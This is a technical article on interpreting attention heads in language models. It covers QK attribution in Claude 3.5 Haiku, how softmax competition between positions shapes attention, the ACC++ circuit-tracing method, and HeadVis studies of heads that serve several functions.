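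If the score came from a single comparison, with one direction on the query side and one on the key side, each entry would be a number for its row times a number for its column. The product of the two diagonal entries would then equal the product of the two off-diagonal entries. Here the products are 3.0 and 0.01, so the matrix has rank at least 2, and the scores must involve at least two separate comparisons.

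Each match can raise the attention score without the other, which matters for steering. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side would subtract 1.6 from the table's total of 3.7, but the match on "Mary" would remain and might be enough for the head to attend to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues don't report steering this prompt, so we don't know whether either match alone would be enough in the real model.

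They also found other contributions, including one from the query-side bias that favors names in general. They call even the picture with two matches a dramatic oversimplification, and the same is probably true of the explanations for the other prompts.

### Antonyms and the feature for "opposite"

In the next example, the heads seem to change the information they move. The prompt is *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, French for *The opposite of "small" is "*, and Haiku answers "grand" ("big"). The frozen graph had edges from features for the concept of "small" to features for the concept of "large", but it didn't show why one led to the other. A feature for "small" shouldn't normally make a model say "large".

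*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used attribution graphs to study Haiku, had earlier hypothesized that the model has "opposite heads" that reverse the meaning of what they copy. Even if such heads exist, something has to activate them on this prompt and not on every prompt that contains the word "petit".

Head loadings showed that only a few heads carried the edges from "small" to "large", as the hypothesis predicts. The QK attributions for these heads suggested at least two mechanisms, involving "opposite" features at the query position and "adjective" features at the key position. Kamath and colleagues tested both kinds of features by steering.

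Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model much less likely to predict "large" in French. It began to predict "petit" itself and words with a similar meaning, such as "peu" ("little") and "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

These errors are what we would expect if the explanation is right. General damage to the model would probably have produced unrelated words, but the model still produced words about smallness and only failed to give the opposite. Information about "petit" may also reach the output by other routes and dominate once the selected heads no longer add "large". The smaller effect of the "adjective" features is harder to interpret, because the heads may also match other features at the same position.

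The experiment covers a single French prompt, so it doesn't show whether the same heads would turn "hot" into "cold", or how much of what they do on ordinary text involves antonyms.

### How the model picks a multiple-choice answer

The multiple-choice prompt asks "In what year did World War II end?" and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The assistant's reply begins with "Answer: (", and Haiku continues with "B". The frozen graph attributes this output to a feature for tokens following "(b)", a direct path from the token "B", and features that promote saying "B", but these don't explain how the model selected 1945.

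Ameisen and colleagues had already worked out part of the explanation by hand. When they froze the attention patterns, the model's answer did not change, so attention must control the choice. They also found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option. Activating these features on option C made the model answer "C".

But they acknowledged that they had not identified the heads involved or shown that the "correct answer" features affect attention from the key side. A change in the residual stream can influence the output in many ways, so the experiment on option C doesn't settle whether they do. They also couldn't rule out a parallel mechanism, in which the model links "B" and "1945" with a shared identifying vector and uses it to attend directly to "B".

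Kamath and colleagues describe the hypothesis they set out to test as a sequence of steps:

1. Information about the label "B" moves to the "1945" token.
2. A "correct answer" feature is active on "1945".
3. A feature at the final position matches the "correct answer" feature, so heads attend to "1945" and copy the information about "B".
4. This information leads later heads to attend to the "B" token itself.

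Luger and colleagues found that a fairly small set of heads carried the relevant edges. In these heads, "correct answer" features contributed to the attention scores from the key side. They describe the matching query-side feature as representing that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, which is the kind of "need answer" feature that was only a guess in the earlier work. The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" features. The heads therefore tend somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the model has to give a multiple-choice answer.

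Kamath and colleagues then steered the "correct answer" features on the key side. In all three interventions they suppressed the features on option B. The first changed nothing else, the second also added the features to A, and the third added them to C instead. For each option, they steered every token from the start of its content to the start of the next option's content, a range that includes the line break and the next label.

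They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. The experiments are better evidence than the earlier one because they change what the heads read on the key side. However, they mainly test the third step and provide less evidence about how the label got to "1945" or whether later heads attend to "B".

The match between these features has been found on more than one prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) studies how a stated harmful intention affects Haiku's answers to 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When no harmful intention was stated, Haiku got every question right, and the answer-selection heads had higher attention scores on the correct option. In one of these heads, "correct answer" and "need answer" features interacted much more strongly than most of 1,000 randomly chosen feature pairs. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, but they make it unlikely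 that the match on the World War II question was a coincidence.

### Can "correct answer" features be the whole mechanism?

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that a model can't rely on these features alone. If the options come before the question, the model processes each option without knowing the question, so no feature on the option's tokens can mark it as correct. The same problem arises if the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, because whether the first option is correct depends on the second.

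The post also reports an experiment with models from the Llama 3 family, comparing prompts that give the question first with prompts that give the options first. It uses three model-task pairs with at least 90% accuracy in both formats. In one pair, Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct answered science questions with 98.6% accuracy when the question came first and 91.8% when the options came first.

For each format, the author listed the heads that together accounted for at least 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The two lists were almost identical, with the highest-ranked heads in the same order. On prompts with the options first, these heads can't rely on a "correct answer" feature on the option's tokens. The author concludes that the models probably use some other mechanism in both formats.

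This conclusion is too strong if it is meant to apply to Haiku. A list of heads shows which heads were important, but the same head could match different features in the two formats. Luger and colleagues found that the answer-selection head in Haiku matches different features on other kinds of text. The post acknowledges that a mechanism based on "correct answer" features could use the same heads, that it only considers direct effects, and that other model families might behave differently.

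Still, the objection limits what we can conclude from the World War II prompt. "Correct answer" features can explain how Haiku selects an option when the question comes first, but some other information has to guide attention when the question comes last. Applying QK attribution to both formats in the same model would show whether the heads use different features for each format or a single feature missing from the current explanation.

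Even in the original format, nobody has explained how the "correct answer" feature became active on "1945". In the graph, it appears to depend on features for 1945 as the end of World War II, which are active on the same token, and on features for the end of the war in the question. But error nodes obscure most of the input from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace it further. We therefore have a reasonable explanation of how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not of how it marks that option.

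### Checking a stated answer: the color of a banana

In another pair of prompts, the question contains a proposed answer and the model only has to check it. Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the stated color, as they had expected it to.

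They first traced each answer back through the attribution graphs. On the yellow prompt, the "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a "plausible properties of things" feature. On the red prompt, the "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a "discordant statements" feature. Each of these features was active on only one of the two prompts.

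Tracing back another step was much less helpful. Both the "plausible properties" and "discordant statements" features received strong input from the "banana" token, mainly from general noun features and some banana features. The set of features differed slightly between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain why one set led to "Yes" and the other to "No".

The difference was in which heads carried the edges. On the yellow prompt, one set of heads attended from the color to "banana", and the researchers call these concordance heads. On the red prompt, a different set did so, which they call discordance heads. QK attributions show why the heads changed:

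| | "Yellow" at the query position, "banana" at the key position | "Red" at the query position, "banana" at the key position |
|---|---|---|
| **Concordance heads** | Raises the attention score | Lowers the attention score |
| **Discordance heads** | Lowers the attention score | Raises the attention score |

Suppose a general noun feature on "banana" has an activation of 2 on both prompts, and the concordance head's OV readout for the "plausible properties" feature is 0.5. If the head gives "banana" a weight of 0.7 on the yellow prompt and 0.1 on the red one, the noun feature contributes

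$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.7 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

The source feature is equally active in both cases, and only the attention weight differs. A discordance head could do the reverse for the "discordant statements" feature. The frozen graph shows the resulting edges correctly, but it has no edge for the difference between the two prompts, the color's influence on attention.

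To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and changed the query-side input to both kinds of heads by adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They describe the steering required as moderate.

In further experiments, scaling the output of just one concordance or discordance head could flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. On the Aunt Sally prompt, by contrast, the researchers had to steer many heads. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the Aunt Sally experiment removed a feature from the heads' QK input instead of scaling their output.

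Changing "No" to "Yes" with the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" with the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that accepting an answer requires more conditions to be met than rejecting one. Several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of the claim, while a single discordance head might be enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without doing the multiplication, because 1023331 is far too large and the product of two even numbers can't end in 1.

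This interpretation is plausible, but the model may instead have been more confident in "No" on the red prompt than in "Yes" on the yellow one. "No" would then take more steering to overturn, however many aspects each head checks. Testing the same heads on many true and false statements that the model answers with similar confidence would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Checking a sum without computing it

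The same heads seem to check simple arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. Kamath and colleagues found that the concordance heads attended more from "23" to the second number in the sum when the sum was correct, while the discordance heads did so more when it was wrong.

Surprisingly, the important features at "23" were those for numbers separated by an interval of 5. They fit both prompts, because 18 and 23 are five apart whether the prompt contains "5" or "6". These features interacted with the feature for "5" or "6" at the key position. With "5", the interaction raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and with "6" it did the reverse.

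The model seems to detect that going from 18 to 23 takes a step of 5, and the heads compare this step with the number in the question. It does not seem to calculate 18+6=24 and then compare the result with 23. Kamath and colleagues say only that they found no clear evidence of that calculation, so it may also happen somewhere that their features don't capture. They report steering experiments for the banana prompt but not for this one.

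They also found a pattern in the heads' weights that doesn't depend on any prompt. Interactions between features through $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ show the same tendency, and computing them doesn't require an SAE. If $v$ is a real eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$v^\top W_{QK}\, v = \lambda\, \lVert v \rVert^2$$

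When the direction $v$ is present at both the query and key positions, the head's score rises if the eigenvalue is positive and falls if it is negative. This fits the idea that concordance heads respond to agreement and discordance heads to disagreement. But the evidence is indirect, because "yellow" and "banana" are different features, and we can't tell from the eigenvalues which features a head will treat as agreeing.

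It is also unclear exactly which information at the attended token the heads use. Their OV circuits somehow turn it into a signal that the statement is plausible or discordant. Kamath and colleagues call their account preliminary and say more work is needed to find out which properties these heads can check.

Independent research on smaller models gives some support to the general idea. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studied how four open language models with a few billion parameters or fewer detect arithmetic errors, and found what it calls consistency heads. Some of these heads have high attention scores when the digits of an arithmetic result match those of the final answer, and others when they don't. This resembles the division between concordance and discordance heads.

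*The Validation Gap* also shows a weakness of checking for consistency. The models had trouble detecting errors that appeared in both the arithmetic result and the final answer. A head that mainly compares the two numbers would miss these errors because the numbers still match. Patching a small subset of the consistency heads significantly improved detection of these errors in all four models.

The comparison with Haiku is limited because consistency heads compare two numbers that both appear in the text, whereas the banana prompt never states a banana's real color. But in both cases, the model seems to use different mechanisms to check an answer than to produce one. A model might therefore be able to solve a problem and still fail to notice a wrong solution, or reject a wrong solution to a problem it can't solve.

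### A suspected case: the word "National"

Researchers have not yet applied QK attribution to every prompt where they suspect attention is important. One untested case is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model, not Haiku, completed with "DAG". The frozen graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying the matching letter in the right place. Other features represent being in an acronym, or in one that starts with N. "National" has minimal influence.

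That could be right, since the prompt already contains the "N" and the model doesn't need to produce it. But if "National" mainly affects attention patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect, a head might use it to find the current position in the acronym and then attend to the next word, "Digital". This would resemble induction, except that the letter "N" would match a word starting with N rather than an earlier copy of itself.

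The steering experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they keep attention patterns fixed. A better test would be to remove features related to "National" from the QK inputs of the heads that attend to "Digital", and see whether the model still continues with "DAG".

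## From attention scores to attention patterns

QK attribution explains an attention score, but a head's output depends on its attention pattern. The softmax computes each attention weight from the score at one key position relative to the scores at all the others. The same score can therefore give a position most of the attention or very little, depending on the other scores. To explain why a head attended to one position, we also need to explain why it didn't attend to the others.

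### Only differences between scores matter

All the weights for one query position have the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels when we divide one weight by another. For two key positions $k$ and $k'$, this gives

$$\log \frac{A(q,k)}{A(q,k')} = s(q,k) - s(q,k')$$

A position whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the pattern.

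Suppose a head chooses between two names. A match with a general "name" feature contributes 4 to both scores, and a match with a "name of aunt or uncle" feature contributes 1 to the first score only:

| | First name | Second name |
|---|---|---|
| **General name match** | 4 | 4 |
| **Aunt-or-uncle match** | 1 | 0 |
| **Attention score** | 5 | 4 |
| **Attention weight** | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The general match is the largest contribution to the first score, at 80% of the total. But without it the scores would be 1 and 0, and the weights would still be 0.73 and 0.27, so the head attends more to the first name entirely because of the smaller match.

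The general match does matter if the head can also attend to other words. A third position with a score of 0 would get a weight of only 0.005, compared with 0.21 without the general match. An explanation of attention therefore depends on which alternative is considered. Here, the general match explains why the head attends to names rather than other words, and the aunt-or-uncle match explains which name it prefers.

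Some contributions to attention scores cancel when key positions are compared. If a model without rotary embeddings adds a constant to all its key vectors, that constant contributes the same amount to every key position's score, so a query feature that matches it strongly has no influence on the pattern through that match. An SAE's key-side bias only nearly cancels, because each position has its own normalization divisor. Query-side biases don't cancel like this, because they interact with features that differ between key positions.

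One remedy is to split the difference between two scores instead of a single score. Leaving normalization and rotary embeddings aside, query feature $i$ and key feature $j$ contribute

$$a_i\, g_{ij}\, \big(c_j(k) - c_j(k')\big)$$

where $c_j(k)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at position $k$. A feature that is equally active at both positions drops out. This works well when there is one obvious rival, but a head usually has many. Against all of them together, the exact relation is

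$$\log \frac{A(q,k)}{1 - A(q,k)} = s(q,k) - \log \sum_{k' \neq k} e^{s(q,k')}$$

The last term combines all the rivals' scores nonlinearly, so it no longer splits into a simple sum over pairs of features.

### What one position's score leaves out

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain the attention pattern. They can compute positive and negative contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so someone has to look for them manually.

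Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention depends partly on inhibition. They only partly understand this head, but controlled tests clearly showed one of its mechanisms. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and saying they are all in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting each set's mean. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities are positively related, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

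In these sentences, nothing about the foreign city seems to attract the head's attention. Suppose the four local cities each have a score of −2, the foreign city has a score of 0, and there are no other tokens. The foreign city then gets a weight of 0.65, compared with 0.20 if the head suppressed nothing. Splitting the foreign city's score would reveal no match, because its higher weight comes from the local cities' negative scores.

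Many heads also attend to the first token by default. The weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no position is relevant. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, note that heads normally put their weight on the first token in such cases and leave these cases out of their analysis. The first token's score then works as a threshold. A match with a score of 5 gets a weight of 0.27 if the first token scores 6, but 0.99 if the first token scores 0. A query feature could make a head attend to a name just by lowering the first token's score.

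This default attention can distort attribution. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace a prediction back to the input tokens through queries, keys and values. They tested GPT-2 small on 100 indirect-object prompts, such as one where John gives Mary a bag. One version of their method ranked the correct name first on 64% of the prompts, and on 99% once they excluded the marker at the start of the text. The marker contributes little to the name-copying heads' output. In a sample of ten prompts, its content had a mean cosine similarity of 0.08 with that output, compared with 0.93 for the correct name.

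Competition also lets a head follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B". The head only needs to score A higher than B. Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4, and ten other tokens score 0. A gets a weight of 0.98 and B gets 0.02. If the text doesn't contain A, B's weight rises to 0.85, although B's score and the contributions to it are unchanged.

Luger and colleagues describe this kind of rule and want to know how often heads use it. They acknowledge that they have studied only one query token and one key token at a time, so they would miss any logic that depends on competition.

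### Position and repeated matches

Competition matters most when several positions match equally well, as when "Sally" could attend to either "Mr." or "Aunt" in a text that contains both. If the same title features are equally active on the two titles, their match with the name adds equally to both attention scores. This match explains why the head attends to titles, but not why it attends to one more than the other.

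How position shows up depends on the model. If the model adds position vectors to the residual stream, they have their own terms in the score, and these remain when the content cancels. With rotary embeddings, position instead changes the weight of each feature pair. Two equally active features at distances $n$ and $n'$ from the query leave a difference of

$$a_i\, c_j\, \big(g_{ij}(n) - g_{ij}(n')\big)$$

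In the earlier example, a pair has a weight of 0.54 at a distance of one token and −0.99 at three. If the two activations multiply to 2, the scores differ by 3.06, and the nearer token gets about 21 times as much attention as the farther one. If we looked only at the nearer token, we would see a match between a name and a title adding 1.08 to the score, but not that the difference in attention was due to distance. Real heads rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so the effect of distance is usually harder to predict than in this example.

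### Explaining the weight instead of the score

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals with competition between positions by explaining the attention weight itself. Its method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), looks for a small set of contributions whose removal would make the head stop attending to a given position.

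The method builds on Franco and Crovella's earlier work, which splits a score using the head's own weights rather than a trained dictionary. A singular value decomposition writes $W_{QK}$ as a sum of paired directions, so that

$$s(q,k) = \sum_m (x_q^\top u_m)\, \sigma_m\, (v_m^\top x_k)$$

Each $u_m$ is a direction the head reads at the query position, $v_m$ is the direction it matches at the key position, and $\sigma_m$ is the strength of the match. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. Franco and Crovella set aside the largest group of terms that summed to zero or less, treating them as noise. This typically left 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three.

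That rule considers a single score, so it could keep a large term that is the same at every key position. A later version, ACC, used a linear stand-in for the softmax, which according to Franco and colleagues added spurious components to the circuits. ACC++ uses the softmax itself:

1. Choose a head, a query position and a key position that gets a lot of attention.
2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of earlier components, which are the token embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs.
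3. Project each component's output onto each direction $u_m$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. Compute what it contributes to the score of every key position, not just the chosen one.
4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the chosen attention weight.
5. Remove the candidate with the highest estimate, recompute the softmax, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention.
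6. Do the same on the key side with the directions $v_m$, removing each candidate from all key positions at once.

The estimate in step 4 uses integrated gradients. If $C_i(k)$ is what candidate $i$ contributes to the score of position $k$, its estimate is

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_k(t)\,\Big(C_i(k) - \sum_{j \le q} p_j(t)\, C_i(j)\Big)\, dt$$

Here $p(t)$ is the attention pattern when every score is multiplied by $t$, so it goes from uniform attention at $t = 0$ to the real pattern at $t = 1$. The part in parentheses is the candidate's contribution to the chosen position minus its attention-weighted average over all positions, as in the softmax derivative.

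A candidate that adds the same amount to every score gets an estimate of zero. If each match in the two-name example were a candidate, the general match would get 0 and the aunt-or-uncle match would get 0.23, the whole rise from 0.50 (an even split) to 0.73. The formula also counts inhibition. In the example with five cities, a candidate that lowers the four local cities' scores would get credit for the foreign city's entire rise from 0.20 to 0.65, even though it adds nothing to that city's own score.

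A circuit traced with ACC++ would still miss the fallback in a rule such as "A if present, otherwise B". When A is present, B's attention weight is too low for ACC++ to trace, so the circuit would explain only the attention to A.

For the main indirect-object experiments, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times the weight each position would get under uniform attention, so with 20 available positions it is 0.125. They chose this value from the distribution of attention weights in their data and acknowledge having no principled rule for it. A lower threshold produces larger circuits, because more candidates must be removed before the weight falls far enough.

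ACC++ builds a circuit for a whole prompt by starting from the components that directly affect the output. It explains the attention of the heads among these components, then does the same for the earlier heads it finds. This requires a single forward pass and no replacement model.

### Biases and rotary embeddings in ACC++

A singular value decomposition needs one matrix per head, but rotary embeddings give the head a different matrix for every distance. ACC++ avoids this by moving the rotation and any bias into the stream vectors:

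$$\tilde{x}_q = W_Q^{+} R_q\, (W_Q\, x_q + b_Q), \qquad \tilde{x}_k = W_K^{+} R_k\, (W_K\, x_k + b_K)$$

$R_q$ and $R_k$ are the rotations for the two positions, $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are the biases, and $W_Q^{+}$ and $W_K^{+}$ are pseudoinverses. Multiplying $\tilde{x}_q$ by $W_Q$ gives exactly the rotated query that the head uses, so $\tilde{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\, \tilde{x}_k$ is the correct score, with the same $W_{QK}$ at every distance. This requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank, and Franco and colleagues checked that they are well-conditioned in the models they studied.

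A rotation changes how much of a component's output lies along each direction, so distance affects which signals ACC++ selects. But the circuit doesn't show whether a signal was strong because of its content or its position.

### A simpler use of the same idea

Chen and colleagues also use the fact that shared terms cancel. They measure how strongly a component influences a head's attention by taking the standard deviation of its contributions across key positions, so the general match in the two-name example scores zero. They tested the measure by blocking components' influence on later attention layers in five Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between the measure and how much blocking damaged the model's predictions averaged 0.72 to 0.86.

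However, the standard deviation doesn't show which position a component favors. When Chen and colleagues trace a prediction back to its tokens, they also use a different rule, which divides a position's credit among components according to their shares of its raw score. In the two-name example, this rule would give 80% of the key-side credit to the match that has no effect. Chen and colleagues describe their method as showing what the model computed rather than what would happen if something changed. ACC++ directly addresses what would happen if something changed, at least for a single head's attention.

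### Tests on indirect-object prompts

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. On indirect-object prompts, its circuits were much smaller than those from ACC:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 small** | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| **Pythia-160M** | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| **Gemma-2 2B** | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

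Most signals used just one of the head's directions. The smaller circuits overlapped with published ones about as well as ACC's did, so ACC probably included many components that the heads didn't need.

The researchers also removed or boosted signals in the running model, because lowering an attention weight doesn't by itself show that a signal matters to the model's answer. This often changed the model's performance on the task, while the same changes to random signals had much weaker effects. The edits were small, with a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 between the residual stream before and after removal.

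They then used ACC++ to test whether a model solves every indirect-object prompt in the same way. They wrote 3,000 prompts, covering 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and traced a circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by how many signals the circuits shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording. For example, prompts about "commuting to" a place contain an extra "to", and their circuit used an additional head to mark the second one. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide sharply by either name order or wording. A circuit found on one prompt may therefore poorly describe how the model handles another prompt that asks for the same thing, and which differences between prompts matter depends on the model.

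The split in GPT-2 small agrees with Ge and colleagues' close reading of two prompts, which found that both name orders use the same heads but different features. One name-copying head, in the tenth layer, receives very different signals in the two cases. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", the signals mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more generic cues about sentence structure. ACC++ uses neither SAEs nor transcoders, so the difference is less likely to be an artifact of Ge and colleagues' dictionaries. Thousands of prompts support the split, but the interpretation of the signals rests on one representative prompt for each order.

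In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese prompts used mostly the same components. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, which suggests that the same heads receive partly different signals in each language.

### The cost of doing without labeled features

ACC++ requires no dictionary, so its candidates account for the whole score with no error term. But its signals are harder to interpret than SAE features. Each singular direction is one axis of a head's weight matrix, and a head with 64 axes has too few to represent each of the thousands of concepts that may appear in its input on a separate axis.

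Franco and colleagues label signals afterwards. One language model reads the passages where a signal is strongest and proposes a description, and another judges whether the description fits those passages better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a description only has to beat chance reliably. In Gemma-2 2B, the median description let the judge sort passages with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The comparable figure for SAE features in earlier research was 76%. Gemma-2 2B is by far the largest of the three models, so it's unclear how readable the signals would be in a model like Haiku.

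The labels are also specific to one head. A signal in ACC++ is one component's output along one head's direction, and another head that responds to the same concept may read that concept along a different direction. An SAE feature, by contrast, has the same direction for every head, so an analyst can follow it from a QK attribution into the attribution graph.

Finally, ACC++ can trace a signal to an MLP but not through it. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2 2B answers "Austin". In the circuit, an MLP writes a signal on "is" that makes a later head attend to tokens with geographic associations, in this case "Dallas". The trace stops at that MLP, so the circuit can't show what caused the MLP to write the signal.

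## Whether one prompt's explanation describes the head

Franco and colleagues found that a circuit traced on one prompt can be a poor guide to another prompt that asks for the same thing. Individual heads raise a similar problem. QK attribution splits one attention score exactly, but Kamath and colleagues warn against reading the result as a description of what the head does. They name each head after its role on the prompt under study, and generally expect it to play other roles on other text.

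One prompt reveals little of a head. The QK circuit fixes a weight for every pair of features in the dictionary, but an attribution includes only the pairs that are active on the prompt. A dictionary of 10 million features, for example, has 100 trillion pairs. If 100 features are active at each position, one attribution covers 10,000 pairs, or one in ten billion. Most of the others probably have little effect on attention, but the attribution can't show which ones have a large effect.

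According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), researchers usually choose a task, find the heads that matter for it, and name them after the task or their attention patterns. The paper argues that the resulting catalog of separate names hides how heads relate to one another, and that a single head can have several functions.

There is some evidence from small open models that one head can have several functions. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) changed individual heads so that they attended strongly to chosen tokens. Changing one head in EuroLLM 1.7B improved accuracy on ContraPro, a test of pronoun translation, for two different choices of token, as did changing one head in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The two choices were closely related, though, so this evidence is fairly mild.

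### Starting from the head instead of the prompt

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, reverses the usual order by having an analyst pick a head first and then look at what it does across a large body of ordinary text. The tool displays passages in which the head attended strongly, the tokens it most often attends from and to, and summary measures for comparing heads. It can also split the attention score for any pair of positions into feature pairs. OV attribution similarly splits the head's output into terms, each pairing a feature at the attended position with a feature that the head writes at the query position.

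To check whether a head does several things, HeadVis uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It collects the token pairs for which the head writes the largest outputs and plots their query, key and output vectors along these directions. Separate clusters in the plots suggest that the head has more than one behavior.

Luger and colleagues treat these plots as a source of hypotheses. Two groups of vectors can differ along a direction that doesn't affect the attention score, and the plot may leave out a difference that does. The researchers used HeadVis to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with very different results.

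### A head that matches rhymes

One way to find induction heads is to rank heads by their induction score, the average attention weight they give to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. This works for literal repeats, but the score doesn't count looser matches.

Luger and colleagues found such a match in a poem. The head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line, to the line break after "dream". The poem contains no earlier "gleam", so this can't be literal induction. They split the score and the output for this pair and compared the largest terms with those of an ordinary induction head:

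| | Literal induction | The match in the poem |
|---|---|---|
| **Query feature** | Current token is X | "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| **Key feature** | Token after X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| **Feature at the attended position** | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
| **Feature the head writes** | Say Y | Say a line break |

The loose match occurs entirely in the QK circuit. Once the head attends to the line break, the OV circuit copies it as usual, which helps the model predict that the new line ends after "gleam".

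This head was the easiest of the four to study, but the explanation comes from one pair of positions in one poem, and Luger and colleagues don't report steering the features. The head also performs literal induction. When "I'm" appears twice in a text, the head attends from the second "I'm" to the token after the first. An analyst who started from that text would probably have concluded that the head repeats tokens, while one who started from the poem might have concluded that it finds rhymes. Both would have found the same kind of copying, so the OV circuit is a safer basis than the QK circuit for a general description of this head.

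### Three behaviors in the line-width head

Researchers had already studied the next head for its role in breaking lines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model tracks line length to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. Heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters in the current line, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate. The line-width head attends from one line break to a previous one and uses the character counts to work out how wide the line was.

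When Luger and colleagues looked at the head on ordinary text, they found two more behaviors. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. The head also attends between the parts of long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The three behaviors formed clear clusters in the plots of the query, key and output vectors. The researchers had labeled the points using simple rules about tokens, without looking at the plots, so the clusters are independent evidence for the division. The three behaviors also covered most of the passages the researchers examined. The researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions.

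It's easy to see how one QK circuit can do this. Suppose that, for the features involved, it is a sum of three separate comparisons:

$$W_{QK} \approx u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top + u_3 v_3^\top$$

If the features for years lie only along $u_1$ and $v_1$, the score between "776" and "1" comes entirely from the first term. A QK attribution on a prompt about 1776 would be correct and complete, but it would not include the other two terms.

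Even for the years, an attribution on one prompt did not reveal the full rule. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attributions suggest that it treats all the years from 1000 to 1999 alike, because they pair a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1". But the attribution for 1776 depends on the pair weight for "776", which does not indicate the weight for "987".

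The simple rule is right for 987 of the 1,000 years, so it would pass most spot checks. Luger and colleagues don't explain why the behavior stops at 1986, and there was no sign of a limit in the attention patterns or the attributions.

The evidence for three separate behaviors is strong but indirect. A direct test would construct three heads, each with one of the behaviors, and check whether together they reproduce the original head. Luger and colleagues suggest this test but have not carried it out. They also don't know whether other heads take part in any of the three behaviors.

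Whether an explanation from one prompt describes the head in general remains open, because a head can be polysemantic without relying on other heads. It can write along many directions, for example using one for years and another for line widths, and later layers can read them separately. Later layers need other neurons to distinguish a polysemantic neuron's meanings, because each neuron writes along only one direction.

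Because the line-width head is polysemantic, removing the whole head to test its role in breaking lines might also make the model worse at reading years and long words. Steering only the relevant features in the head's QK input, as Kamath and colleagues did on the Aunt Sally prompt, reduces this risk.

### Is answer selection one behavior or many?

The answer-selection head, which matched "correct answer" features on the World War II question, has a much wider role than selecting answers. None of the passages on which it attends most strongly contains a multiple-choice question. This is expected, because such questions are a small share of ordinary text and a model is unlikely to use a whole head for them.

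The methods that worked for the line-width head were of little use here. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head does, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in the middle layers. In the PCA plots, the vectors formed one continuous cloud.

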